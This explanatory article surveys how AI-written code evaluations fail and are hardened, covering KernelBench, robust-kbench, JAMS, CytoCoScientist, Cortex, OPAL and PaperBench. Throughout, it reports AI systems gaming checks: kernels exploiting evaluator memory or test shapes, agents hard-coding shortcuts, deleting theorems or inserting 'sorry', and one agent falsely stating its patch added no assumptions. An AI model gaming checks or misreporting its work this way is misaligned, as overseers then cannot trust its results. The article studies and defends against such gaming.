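Outside users tested the kernels, and one of them, @main_horse on X, helped the company find the problem. The company added a passage to the report saying that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In a second statement, the company changed that phrase to "in a number of cases". Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a personal wiki page, dates this statement to 22 February. The technology site Hackster printed part of the statement above its original article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer"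 Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. In that part, the company apologised and promised to revise its results.

The only corrected figure from that time is rough. Chief executive David Ha said preliminary results would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times as fast, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. The median speedup of 1.52 was already in that range, so the correction mainly affected the extreme claims.

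*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, describes a similar fault. A kernel that computes nothing can pass if the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the reference program's answer. As with the agent that removed its log markers, the measurement relied on something the candidate could affect. The remedy is to isolate the evaluator from submitted code, as the later benchmark Singularity-Bench attempts to do.

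Six days before the announcement, the AI evaluation group METR published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), for which it had removed 43 unsuitable KernelBench tasks. Lange, Prasad and colleagues knew of this work but kept all the tasks so they could compare their results with KernelBench's. They say they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs.

### How a wrong kernel can pass

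In the usual test, the evaluator compiles the kernel, runs it and the PyTorch reference on the same random inputs, compares the outputs, and times the kernel if they match. KernelBench uses five random inputs, all of the same shape.

The outputs need not match exactly, because two sound programs may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The usual rule accepts an output *x* when the reference gives *y* if, at every position,

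|*x* − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*|

Here *a* is the absolute tolerance and *r* the relative tolerance. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. Two simple kernels show how this can go wrong:

| Operation | Random input | Correct output | Kernel's output | Largest error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 | The input, unchanged | 0 | Pass |
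| Softmax, which turns numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 | 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 | About 0.0006 to 0.0016 at each position | 0 at each position | About 0.0016 | Pass |

The first kernel passes because the inputs vary too little. If the evaluator draws every input from between 0 and 1, a negative input would expose the fault, but more tests from the same range would not. The second kernel passes because the tolerance is several times larger than the correct values. Measuring the error relative to the size of the whole output would show an error of 100 percent.

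Both faults have occurred in practice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input's shape matched the test input's. The standard check accepted the kernel and recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an output of all zeros would pass 4 of 60 KernelBench tasks at a tolerance of 0.01. One of these tasks was a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers, where the average correct value is about 0.0000025. Two wrong kernels passed this task in the researchers' experiments. One filled only 0.3 percent of its output and scored a 283x speedup, which the researchers investigated because no real kernel could be that fast. The other applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row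 added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a believable 1.741x speedup, and for two days the researchers regarded it as their best result.

On some tasks, a kernel can skip most of the work and still produce the correct output. One KernelBench task normalises groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, then takes the average of them all. The answer is always zero, so a program that just returns zero is correct, and better test inputs or tolerances would not reject it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore excluded the task, on which the AI CUDA Engineer report had highlighted a 112-fold speed-up.

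### robust-kbench: more conditions and fewer tasks

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI published a redesigned benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes, initial weights and random seeds. Sakana AI now shows the paper's abstract on the page that originally announced the AI CUDA Engineer.

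For one network layer, the settings include batches of 4 and 64 examples, 10 and 4,096 outputs, and two ways of choosing the initial weights. Some tasks also test the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust a network during training. A kernel must pass every test, with both tolerances set to 0.00001. These tolerances would still be too loose for the softmax with 393,216 numbers per row, because its correct values are smaller than 0.00001.

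The researchers also filtered the first 200 KernelBench tasks, using rules inspired by METR's. They flagged a task if:

- all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01;
- its outputs varied by less than 0.01 across random seeds;
- its outputs were nearly uniform along an axis;
- changing the input changed the output by less than 0.01;
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the PyTorch baseline inefficient or redundant.

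Their lists contain 88 tasks. For 62 of these, the baseline was the only fault. The other 26 had outputs that made a correctness test unreliable. The February report highlighted four kernels for fused operations, which combine several steps, and all four were for tasks on the lists.

Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an improved version of their system on the 200 tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. Excluding the flagged tasks reduced the average to 1.49 times. They do not report how many of the 186 original successes remained. The drop does not measure how many kernels were wrong, because most of the excluded tasks had a slow baseline rather than a weak correctness test.

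The paper's two examples of "cheating" kernels both use valid shortcuts. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than PyTorch because it scales each row directly, while the baseline performs a full matrix multiplication. The other is 124 times faster because it replaces the softmax of a single number with 1, which is always the right answer. These speed-ups are weak evidence of skill in writing kernels.

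The first kernel does have a fault that testing only one matrix size can miss. It processes 128 columns at a time. If the matrix's width is not a multiple of 128, the code writes zeros past the end of a row, where they can overwrite results in the next row.

In its update, Stanford Scaling Intelligence instead repaired most of the flawed tasks and kept redundant operations that also occur in real code. Removing a redundant operation can be a useful optimisation, so excluding every task that contains one would discard some improvements.

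robust-kbench also has a prescreening step, because compiling a kernel takes at least a minute. In each round, the system writes eight kernels, and three language-model reviewers look for compilation, memory and numerical errors. The four kernels with the most approvals go on to the GPU tests. The reviewers were 82, 80 and 73 percent accurate on their respective errors, each measured on only 30 kernels. With them, the share of valid kernels in the forward-pass tests rose from between 55 and 70 percent to between 80 and 85 percent. A mistaken approval costs only a GPU test, but the system always drops four kernels, even if all eight are sound.

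### What kernel benchmarks check in 2026

KernelBench-Verified runs each kernel on the original test data and on three altered copies: one multiplied by 3, one multiplied by 0.01, and one with the signs reversed. A kernel that fails on any of the four counts as incorrect. The sign reversal catches the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged.

GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the standard protocol, but only 0.88 times as fast under the new one. A faster PyTorch setting caused most of the drop, while the new inputs affected 11.6 percent of problems.

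Zhang, Yu and colleagues deliberately keep the input shapes fixed, because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) shows that testing with fixed shapes can miss faults. Sarkar planted a fault in a softmax kernel that appeared only when a row did not fill the kernel's fixed-size block. The kernel failed on 6 of 10 inputs with awkward sizes and on none of 10 with regular sizes. His full test caught all nine planted faults and passed all 15 sound kernels, but planted faults do not show how often language models make such mistakes.

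Whether fixed shapes are acceptable depends on what the kernel is for. A kernel for one known network may need to handle only one shape, while a replacement for a general PyTorch function must handle many. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) uses around 16 shapes for many problems and sets tolerances from repeated runs of the reference program, so the permitted error reflects how much a correct program's output varies.

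Other benchmarks add checks before and after the numerical comparison. *KernelGenBench* (2026) scans the code for forbidden library calls and counts a kernel as a clean pass only if it passes every test case and every available check against gaming. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) includes corner cases in its correctness test and then times each shape in a separate process.

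Estimates of the standard check's error rate depend on what counts as wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) used extra tests, written by a language model and verified by hand, and concluded that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percent.

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) applied stricter tests to 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted. The standard check passed 1,487 kernels that failed their tests, while only 14 failed the standard check but passed theirs. They found that 39.5 percent of the kernels had faults that would count as faults at any numerical tolerance, such as giving different answers on repeated runs.

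Most of that 39.5 percent came from one test, which puts infinities and "not a number" values in the input and requires the kernel to pass them on as PyTorch does. Without this test, the figure is 8.7 percent. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch function should behave the same way, and that hiding an invalid value can conceal an error during training. But the test can falsely reject a kernel that will never receive such values.

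Stricter checks can also be faulty. Agarwal and colleagues at first gave the reference and the candidate different random weights, which made three correct kernels appear to have errors of 140 percent. They found ten measurement errors in their experiments, four of them by running a kernel they knew to be correct through the whole process.

### Why a search finds the errors in its check

Even if a check admits only a small share of wrong kernels, many of the fastest kernels can be wrong. The AI CUDA Engineer's archive has about 70 accepted kernels per task (17,481 / 250). Suppose that each accepted kernel independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and that wrong kernels always run faster than correct ones because they skip the work. The fastest kernel would then be wrong on about half of the tasks (1 − 0.99⁷⁰), but a reviewer who inspected 20 accepted kernels at random would have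 an 82 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

If an incorrect kernel is accepted, its error can also spread to later kernels, as an exploit can in Hyperagents. This is because the AI CUDA Engineer shows its language models up to five accepted kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for a better one.

Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 kernels that the archive recorded as correct. Only one failed their main test of numerical values, but 43 failed at least one test unrelated to numerical precision, mostly because they worked for too few input shapes. This fits the company's first statement that few kernels avoided the check. However, Shah and Shrestha took the first eligible kernels in one part of the archive, not the fastest, so their sample is weak evidence about the record speed-ups.

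The fastest kernels therefore need the closest inspection, as Stanford Scaling Intelligence also recommends. Its update compares each running time with the hardware's limits. For example, an NVIDIA H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format, so a shorter time points to a fault in the kernel or the measurement. SOL-ExecBench calculates such limits for all its problems, and its harness also checks for known ways of gaming the score. Lin and colleagues report that 14.5 percent of their agent's submissions were flagged for gaming.

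A cap on speedup would reject the softmax kernel that scored a 283x speedup, but not necessarily the one that scored 1.741x. Checking that each row of the output sums to 1 would reject both.

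## JAMS and CytoCoScientist: refusing programs that take shortcuts or leak data

The AI CUDA Engineer's check passed kernels that gave wrong answers. A program can also give right answers but earn an undeserved score by relying on the format of the test questions or on data it should not have used. Two systems from November 2026 refuse such programs. JAMS checks for shortcuts before scoring, while CytoCoScientist checks for leaked data after scoring and decides which programs can serve as a basis for later ones.

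### Programs that answered without the model

*JAMS* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concerns decision models, which take a text and a fixed list of options and give each option a probability. A bank might use one to sort customers' messages into 77 types of request. An ordinary language model can serve as a decision model without further training if a program prompts it suitably and combines its answers. The program might use a separate prompt for each option, or list all the options in several orders and average the results. JAMS searches for a better program of this kind, one that also works on tasks and models not used in the search.

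In a pilot study, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite the program without restrictions. One of the eleven tasks was controlling household devices in response to requests with a fixed format. The agent wrote about 250 lines of rules that read the request, the device states and the room names directly. In the run with the larger of two language models, this program got 96.9 percent of 64 held-out cases right without calling the model. An existing method called LLM2Jev made 3,070 calls and solved none of the cases.

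The agent wrote similar rules for other tasks, including lists of phishing sites. In the same run, the average held-out score rose from 62.8 to 83.0 percent. The held-out cases came from the same tasks as the training cases, so they could not expose the shortcuts. On a separate benchmark of 231 questions, none of the task-specific rules applied.

Whether such a program is a shortcut depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to control household devices would do better with the 250 lines of rules, since the final JAMS program solved only 10.9 percent of that task's cases with the same language model. Hu and colleagues wanted a general method, so they required every decision to come from the model.

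### Perturbation tests and a judge

A JAMS candidate first goes through checks that use fewer resources. The system checks its syntax and imports, runs it with a stand-in for the language model, and then runs it on 16 real training cases. A candidate that passes these checks goes to a two-part gate, and the system scores it only if it passes both parts.

The first part is a set of perturbation tests, which change details of a request that should not affect the answer. The tests use five invented tasks, each in four versions: the original, one with renamed input fields, one with reworded instructions and one with shuffled options. The system runs each version with two random seeds, 40 runs in total, using a simulated model in place of the real one. A sound program must call the model before it favours any option, and its choice must follow the options rather than their positions. The system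 also removes the data from the program's prompts and compares what remains, which reveals whether the program behaves differently when a field is renamed.

Suppose a program calls the model once, ignores the reply and gives the first option a probability of 90 percent. In an invented task about where to store a parcel, the simulated model prefers the cellar:

| Order of the options | A sound program chooses | This program chooses |
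|---|---|---|
| Cellar, attic, garage, shed | Cellar | Cellar |
| Garage, shed, cellar, attic | Cellar | Garage |

The program looks sound in the first run, and counting its model calls would not expose the fault, but the shuffled run does. A random shuffle of four options leaves the first one in place a quarter of the time, so a single shuffled run could miss the fault. Ten of the 40 runs use shuffled options, and if each had four options and an independent shuffle, the program would go undetected in all ten about once in a million times. The simulated model makes the result easier to interpret because its preference can stay fixed, while a real model's answer may change with the order of the options.

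The tests cannot detect code that runs only on real data. For example, a special branch for requests with a field called `device_states` will not run on an invented task without that field. The second part of the gate therefore has a language model read the code. This judge receives the test records and a list of ten rules, and the gate refuses any program that breaks one of them. Among other things, the rules forbid answering without the model, searching the text for keywords, memorising training examples and carrying information from one request to the next.

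The judge comes from a different model family than the coding agent. It receives no data, no scores and none of the agent's reasoning, so a high score cannot influence it. But it does receive any comments in the code, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that explanatory text around code can mislead such judges.

When a candidate fails, the agent receives the reasons and can try again, with up to four attempts per round. In the main search, 68 of 168 attempts failed some check, but all 100 rounds ended with an admitted program. The 68 failures include syntax errors and crashes, so the count does not measure how often the agent tried a shortcut.

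### What the JAMS calibration covers

Before the search, Hu and colleagues tested the gate on 26 programs from the pilot that took shortcuts and three generic programs that did not. The gate refused all 26 and admitted the other three.

The 26 programs were easy cases because each broke at least four of the ten rules, and the researchers had designed the gate in response to the pilot that produced them. None broke the rule against carrying information between requests or the rule against getting around time and call limits, so the calibration did not test whether the judge can detect those faults.

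Three sound programs are too few to measure how often the gate rejects sound programs. A gate that refused half of them would still admit three in a row 12.5 percent of the time. Some rules could plausibly cause false rejections. For example, a program that splits long documents at their headings might break the rule against searching for patterns, even though splitting could help on any task. The seven existing methods compared with JAMS could have supplied more test cases, because all of them can be written as JAMS programs.

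The gate is also slow. A review took 627 seconds on average, almost ten times the roughly 66 seconds that the final program needed to answer all 1,556 validation questions. The gate's benefit therefore has to come from keeping shortcuts out of the search rather than from saving evaluation time.

Hu and colleagues did not run the same search without the gate. The pilot is the closest comparison, but it started from LLM2Jev instead of from nothing, ran for only 13 rounds per model and trained on five of the tasks reserved for the main study's final evaluation. The final JAMS program averaged 60.0 percent on six unseen tasks across five language models, compared with 55.6 percent for the best existing method, and it called the model for every question. The gated search therefore found a program that works beyond its training tasks, but how much the gate contributed is unknown. Hu and colleagues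 write that the gate "reduces but does not eliminate shortcuts".

### CytoCoScientist's checks before scoring

*CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that carries out long biological studies. In two of its five studies, the agents write programs that a fixed evaluator scores. In one of these, on lung cancer survival, a program learns from the molecular measurements and survival records of 336 patients, then estimates the risk of death for 84 others. Its score is the share of comparable pairs in which it gives the higher risk to the patient who died first, with ties counted as half.

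Before scoring, the system prescreens each program for five kinds of fault. The examples are invented:

| Check | Example from the survival study |
|---|---|
| Editable scope | The program changes a file other than the three it may edit |
| Input and output contracts | It lists the patients in the wrong order |
| Exceptions | It crashes when a measurement is missing |
| Missing values | One patient's risk is "not a number" |
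| Collapsed outputs | Every patient gets the same risk |

Without the last check, a bug that erased all the measurements could look like a weak but working method. The program would give every patient the same predicted risk, so every pair would be a tie and the score would be exactly 0.5. The best program in the study scored only 0.6458.

The other study removes noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Of its 63 candidates, seven failed before scoring. Three failed at code generation, two crashed, one was a duplicate and one produced malformed output.

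### Faults in the candidate and faults in the evaluator

When a run fails, CytoCoScientist distinguishes faults in the candidate from faults in the evaluator or its environment. If the candidate is at fault, for example because it tries to read a column that isn't in the data, the system sends its code and the error message for repair. If the fault is elsewhere, such as a full disk on the evaluator, the system retries the run or flags the problem and leaves the candidate's rating unchanged.

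Huo and colleagues do not explain how the system distinguishes failures caused by the program from those caused by the evaluator, and some errors could be either. For example, a program can run out of memory because it wastes memory or because another job is using it. Running a program known to work under the same conditions would help, because if it also failed, the evaluator would probably be at fault.

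*Cortex* (Giampieri, October 2026), a tool that tests whether new written instructions help a coding agent, has more explicit rules. It treats an attempt as invalid, not failed, if the agent could not log in, a required service was down or the task did not reset properly. A timeout counts as a failure unless the machine was overloaded. If any attempt in a batch is invalid, the scoring script requires the whole batch to be rerun.

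In one run, the language model directing the search ignored such a request. Cortex had tested an instruction about handling money, which gained five passes and lost none. In seven attempts, however, the tool could not determine whether the instruction had reached the agent, so the script called for a repeat. No code stopped the model from treating this measurement problem as a refusal, and it discarded the instruction and wrote a narrower one. Cortex kept that version and a later one, but neither loaded in any of 30 test attempts on money tasks, and the pass rate stayed at 26.7 percent.

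### Review after scoring

Leakage occurs when information from the evaluation data reaches a program that should have learned without it. In the survival study, a program might fill in missing measurements with averages over all 420 patients. The program would pass the prescreening even though those averages include the 84 evaluation patients. After scoring, a language model therefore reviews the code changes, logs and outputs for leakage and for attempts to game the score. The reviewer is the same model as the system's main agent, and related models write the programs, so the reviewer may miss the same problems they do. JAMS reduces that risk by using a judge from another model family.

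CytoCoScientist keeps a program out of the rankings and the pool of parents until it passes the review. Otherwise a leak could spread from parent to child, as an exploit can in Hyperagents, and sound programs would have to compete with programs with inflated scores. A sound program with a low score can still become a parent. When the system refuses a program, it keeps the diagnosis and adds a failure penalty for that program's parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, ignores broken children when it chooses parents.

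The reviewer was much stricter in the survival study than in the noise-removal study. It accepted only 3 of the 32 survival candidates, sent 21 back for repair and rejected 8, but it accepted 44 of the 63 noise-removal candidates.

The first survival program combined all three types of measurement in a single model and scored 0.6382. The reviewer rejected it and later accepted a program that fitted a separate model to each type and scored only 0.5954. Further changes to that design produced the final program, which scored 0.6458. Huo and colleagues present this as putting validity above the score, but the reviewer's stated objection to the first program was how it combined measurements, not a leak. The final program scored 0.0077 higher than the first, a difference of roughly ten of 1,368 patient pairs. The researchers did not run a search that built on the rejected program, so they cannot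 show that rejecting it helped.

Code review also misses a leak caused by the search itself. The system chose among the 32 candidates by their scores on the same 84 patients, so luck may have inflated the winning score.

At the end, the system runs the selected program again under the same conditions and compares the two scores, which matched exactly in both studies. A mismatch could reveal randomness that the fixed seed did not control, but a program with a leak would get the same inflated score both times.

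### Rules that anyone can recompute and judges that may err

The perturbation tests and the prescreening apply fixed rules, so anyone with the same program, test data and random seeds can recompute the verdict. If a rule is wrong, its author can correct it, but a rule catches only the faults its author anticipated.

A language-model judge can infer what code is for. For example, it can recognize that a list of phishing sites serves only one task, even without a rule about phishing. Zhang and colleagues used two such judges for KernelBench-Verified. The judges reviewed 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and appeared faster than PyTorch, and the audit confirmed six more cases of gaming. The judges could also answer "uncertain", which allows a system to send doubtful cases for further tests.

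Judges also make mistakes, and MetaShare avoids using one because of known biases. Cortex has an optional judge, a decision model called Jev, which may suggest what to test but not decide what to keep. Giampieri later used Jev to rate how relevant each candidate instruction was to the tasks on which that instruction had loaded. Skipping every candidate rated below 35 percent would have avoided three tests of instructions that Cortex later discarded, but it would also have lost 6 of the 18 instructions that Cortex kept after measuring their effect.

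In JAMS and CytoCoScientist, the judge's approval cannot override a failed fixed check. This guards against false admissions but increases false rejections, because either the fixed checks or the judge can refuse a sound program. If the fixed checks refused 2 percent of sound programs and the judge independently refused 10 percent, together they would refuse 11.8 percent.

The harm done by a false rejection depends on what the system does next. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained to write machine-learning programs, in which a judge checks the code for gaming before it runs. Flagged code is never run and receives a reward of −0.5, so a mistaken verdict would train the model to avoid a sound approach. In JAMS, the agent gets an explanation of the rejection and can try again.

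### Measuring false rejection with known answers

Giampieri tested Cortex's gates on 29 instructions, after deciding the correct verdict for each. Some were rules, which load automatically when the agent opens a matching file. Others were skills, which the agent normally sees as a short description and must choose to open in full.

Cortex checks an instruction's measured effect as well as its validity. It runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the instruction, first in a short trial and then three times per task. It keeps the instruction only if the agent used it, total passes rose by at least two, and no task got worse by more than a small tolerance. Tasks that the agent had always passed get no tolerance, but Cortex retests an apparent loss before rejecting an instruction for that reason alone.

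| Type of instruction | Tested | Kept | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 20 | 0 | The agent never opened them |
| Harmful | 5 | 0 | The agent never opened two, and the other three got no verdict |
| Known to be good | 4 | 2 | The agent never opened them |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because a calibration set has to give each fault a chance to appear and these tests mostly did not. The agent never opened the useless instructions, so the test did not show whether Cortex would reject useless advice that the agent had read. The three harmful rules did load, but mostly on tasks that the agent already failed, where they could do no visible damage. One of them broke a task that the agent had passed without it, but Cortex still reached no verdict because no task in that trial could have shown an improvement.

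Cortex's gates rejected two of the four good instructions, a false-rejection rate of 50 percent. With only four cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 93 percent. Whether these rejections were errors is also debatable. Both instructions were skills with correct advice, but in a later experiment the agent opened neither in 90 attempts, and its results on the relevant tasks were almost the same as without any instructions.

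That ambiguity would not arise for JAMS, whose gate should admit any program that follows the rules, regardless of how well it performs. It would take about 29 varied examples, all admitted, to show with 95 percent confidence that such a gate refuses fewer than 10 percent of sound programs (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05), and JAMS used three. Huo and colleagues do not report such a test for CytoCoScientist, so the number of mistaken rejections among its eight survival programs is unknown.

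## OPAL and PaperBench: rebuilding the submission in a clean environment

CytoCoScientist ends a study by running the selected program again under the same conditions. If the program depends on a file that an agent left on the disk, both runs will find it and the scores will match, so the rerun won't reveal the dependency. OPAL and PaperBench, two benchmarks for coding agents, avoid this problem by moving the submission to an environment that the agent has never used and rebuilding or rerunning it there before grading.

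### Clean rebuilds, reproducible builds and repeatable scores

A clean rebuild deletes everything the proposer compiled or cached, then builds the program from source in a fresh environment. This shows that the source code alone can produce the program the evaluator scores.

According to the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and follows the same instructions in the same environment can "recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". Artifacts are the main products of a build, such as executables, and do not usually include logs. To test a build, someone repeats it and compares the files, usually by their cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if a file changes. The comparison holds only for a stated environment because a new compiler version is likely to produce different output from the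 same source, as the project's *What's in a build environment?* explains. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* calls a build "verified" only once someone has independently reproduced it.

A score is repeatable if evaluating the same program again gives the same score, or one within a stated margin.

A program can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the bug-repair harness records the time of each build in its package. A clean rebuild succeeds, but two builds never match exactly, so the build is not reproducible. Removing the timestamp could make it reproducible, but the harness would still call a language model whose answers vary, so the harness might repair 31 bugs in one run and 28 in the next with identical files.

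A pass-or-fail verdict can be steadier than a score. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), which evaluates changes to websites, graded scores varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 0.09, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a language model's choice of words least random. The pass-or-fail verdict matched in all 15 pairs of runs compared. But with only 15 pairs, a verdict that changed between runs 18 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no change.

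### One patch through OPAL's gate

*OPAL* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) had agents improve existing projects in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each of the 162 tasks targets one of six measures, such as code length, the number of duplicated theorems or the work Lean does to process the project. The agent may edit files throughout the project, and gets up to 250 turns and six hours.

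One task asked for a reduction in Lean's work on a project about turning a sphere inside out. The agent found a slow proof that the maintainers had already flagged and replaced fourteen lines with three. Its patch then went through these steps:

1. The gate exported the original project again from a trusted snapshot, to serve as the baseline.
2. It took the source from the agent's directory, deleted all the build files and rebuilt the project.
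3. It checked the patched project against a set of rules, called the semantic-preservation contract.
4. It measured both versions on all six measures and issued a verdict.

The patch reduced Lean's work by 8.4 percent, shortened the code slightly and changed none of the other measures, so it passed.

The gate treats everything in the agent's working directory as under the agent's control, so it ignores the agent's measurements and its copy of the baseline. Deleting the build files matters because Lean stores compiled modules on disk for other modules to load. If the agent changed a theorem's source but an old compiled version remained, the build could use the old version and hide an error.

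Python's `py_compile`, which MetaShare uses, only translates code, but rebuilding a Lean project can also run the project's code, because Lean files can contain programs that execute during compilation. OPAL's gate therefore runs its checks and measurements in single-use containers that hold no credentials, so code in a patch has no access keys to misuse and any changes it makes to a container disappear afterwards. Each container also gets a fresh home directory, so settings and caches from the agent's session cannot affect the result.

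Baseline builds share a cache to avoid compiling the same trusted code repeatedly, but each patch gets a private one. Liu and colleagues do not explain this choice, but a shared cache would let one patch affect the evaluation of another. For example, if code in a patch replaced a compiled baseline module with a slower version, later patches to that project would seem to make it faster even if they changed nothing. With a private cache, the replacement could affect only the evaluation of the patch that made it.

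### What the contract protects

A clean rebuild can confirm that Lean accepts the source, but it could still pass if an agent shortened the project by deleting half of its theorems. The contract prevents this with the project's blueprint, a written proof plan that links to the corresponding definitions and theorems in the code. The linked items defined in the project, called anchors, must keep their meaning. In four projects the researchers measured, anchors made up 5 to 19 percent of all definitions and theorems. The agent may rewrite the proofs of anchored theorems and restate the other theorems, but it may not delete anything unless the task allows it.

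Besides the text of the anchored theorems, the contract also compares every project definition they depend on, because an agent could change what a theorem means without changing its text. For example, if a theorem states that every "tidy" number is even, and the agent redefines "tidy" to mean "equal to zero", the text stays the same but the theorem becomes trivial.

The contract has eight rules, with a separate audit for deletions. A patch that satisfies them all can still receive any of the four verdicts, depending on its measurements:

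| Verdict | Condition | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The patch breaks a rule, or makes another measure worse by more than a set allowance | 34 |
| No gain | It follows the rules but brings no improvement | 6 |
| Trade-off pass | It improves the target measure and makes another worse within the allowance | 22 |
| Clean pass | It improves the target measure and makes no other worse | 100 |

These results come from one run per task with Claude Opus 4.8. The 34 failures had the following causes, and some patches had more than one:

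| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| The project did not build | 12 |
| A definition behind an anchored statement changed | 9 |
| A definition or theorem disappeared without permission | 7 |
| An anchored statement changed | 4 |
| Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies proofs, did not confirm the result on a second check | 3 |
| The project relied on more unproved assumptions | 3 |
| A module was missing from the build | 1 |
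| The patch broke the rule on resource limits and other settings | 1 |
| Lean's work increased beyond the allowance | 1 |

In several of the build failures, the agent had stopped on its own after concluding that its patch worked. Leftover compiled files in its directory could explain some of these cases, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many patches built in that directory and failed in the clean environment.

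Two of the patches that relied on more unproved assumptions removed 34 of 36 duplicated theorems from a project on prime numbers. The agent replaced some local proofs with references to identical theorems elsewhere. Those theorems relied on compiled calculations whose results Lean's kernel does not recheck, so an anchored theorem gained eight new assumptions. In one of its final reports, the agent stated that the change added no new assumptions.

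The rejection of the third patch is more doubtful. The patch reduced Lean's work by 21.8 percent, the largest apparent gain of any patch in the main experiment. It also added three small theorems that depended on existing unfinished proofs, raising the number of items with such a dependency from 2,430 to 2,433. Since the increase equals the number of new theorems, the patch probably did not weaken any existing result, but the rule forbids any increase. The contract can also reject a harmless renaming, because it treats the old name as deleted, and it rejects an anchored theorem that the agent has made more general.

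### How much the contract contributes

Liu and colleagues tested the contract on 30 of the tasks. In one condition, the agent did not know the rules and the system accepted any patch that improved the target measure. It accepted 27, but 13 failed when the researchers applied the full contract. When the agent could read the rules but the system did not enforce them, only 2 of 27 accepted patches failed. With enforcement, 26 of the 30 patches passed. Telling the agent the rules therefore prevented most violations, but finding the rest still required the checks.

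In the condition without rules, one agent shortened a project's code by 30.1 percent by replacing proofs with `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a proof, and deleting 265 definitions and theorems. The project still built, so the patch would have passed a check that relied only on a clean rebuild. A limit on suspiciously large gains, like the one in *Infinity Machine*, would have missed many such patches, because the false gains ranged from 0.04 to 100 percent.

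These experiments varied the contract and the agent's tools but always kept the clean rebuild, so they do not show how often leftover files would have changed a verdict.

OPAL rebuilds the submission in a clean environment. It also forbids changes to the Lean version and the dependency list, which helps keep the environment fixed. However, it does not compare the files from two builds, so it does not show that the build is reproducible.

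The scores should be largely repeatable for a given patch, because five of the six measures count features of the code. The sixth, Lean's own count of its work, varied slightly when the researchers measured three projects five times each, by at most about 0.03 percent for large projects. Because the gate accepts any improvement, however small, random variation could determine whether it accepts a patch that changes this count by less than that.

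### PaperBench: regenerating results on a fresh machine

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) applies a clean run to experiments instead of proofs. It gives agents 20 machine-learning papers to replicate. The agent writes the code from scratch and submits a Git repository containing a script called `reproduce.sh`, which must run the experiments and generate the results.

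After the agent finishes, the evaluator copies the submission to a fresh virtual machine with an NVIDIA A10 graphics processor and runs the script. The instructions limit the repository to 1 gigabyte and warn that files the agent has not added to it will be lost. They also allow the script up to seven days, but the researchers limited it to 12 hours in their tests. Every script finished within that limit, in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most agents did not attempt the papers' full experiments.

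A language model then grades the submission against a detailed list of criteria. What it reads depends on the type of criterion:

| Type | Question | Evidence, besides the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code appear to implement the method correctly? | Source code and script |
| Execution | Did the script successfully run the experiment? | Source code, script and log |
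| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper? | Script, log, and files that the script created or changed |

The last row acts as an admission check on evidence. If an agent includes a table of results from its own machine, the grader does not see it when judging the results, because the table predates the start of the clean run.

A program could still pass this check by writing stored numbers to a new file. The grader reads `reproduce.sh` but not the other source code when it judges whether results match, so it could miss this. The clean run shows that the script can produce the file on a fresh machine, but not that the numbers come from a real experiment.

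A failed build disqualifies the whole submission in OPAL, but a failed run does not in PaperBench. A submission without the script scores zero on execution and results, but can still earn credit for its code. The final score is a weighted average of all the criteria.

The best agent in PaperBench's main 2025 experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but the breakdown shows why running the code matters. The agent scored 35.4 percent for code development, 1.8 percent for execution and 0.7 percent for matching results. The low execution score could reflect code that the agent's script never called, as well as code that crashed.

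PaperBench also has a cheaper version that grades only the code and skips the clean run. Grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66, and this version doesn't require a GPU. It is a weak substitute for the full benchmark, though, since the correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48.

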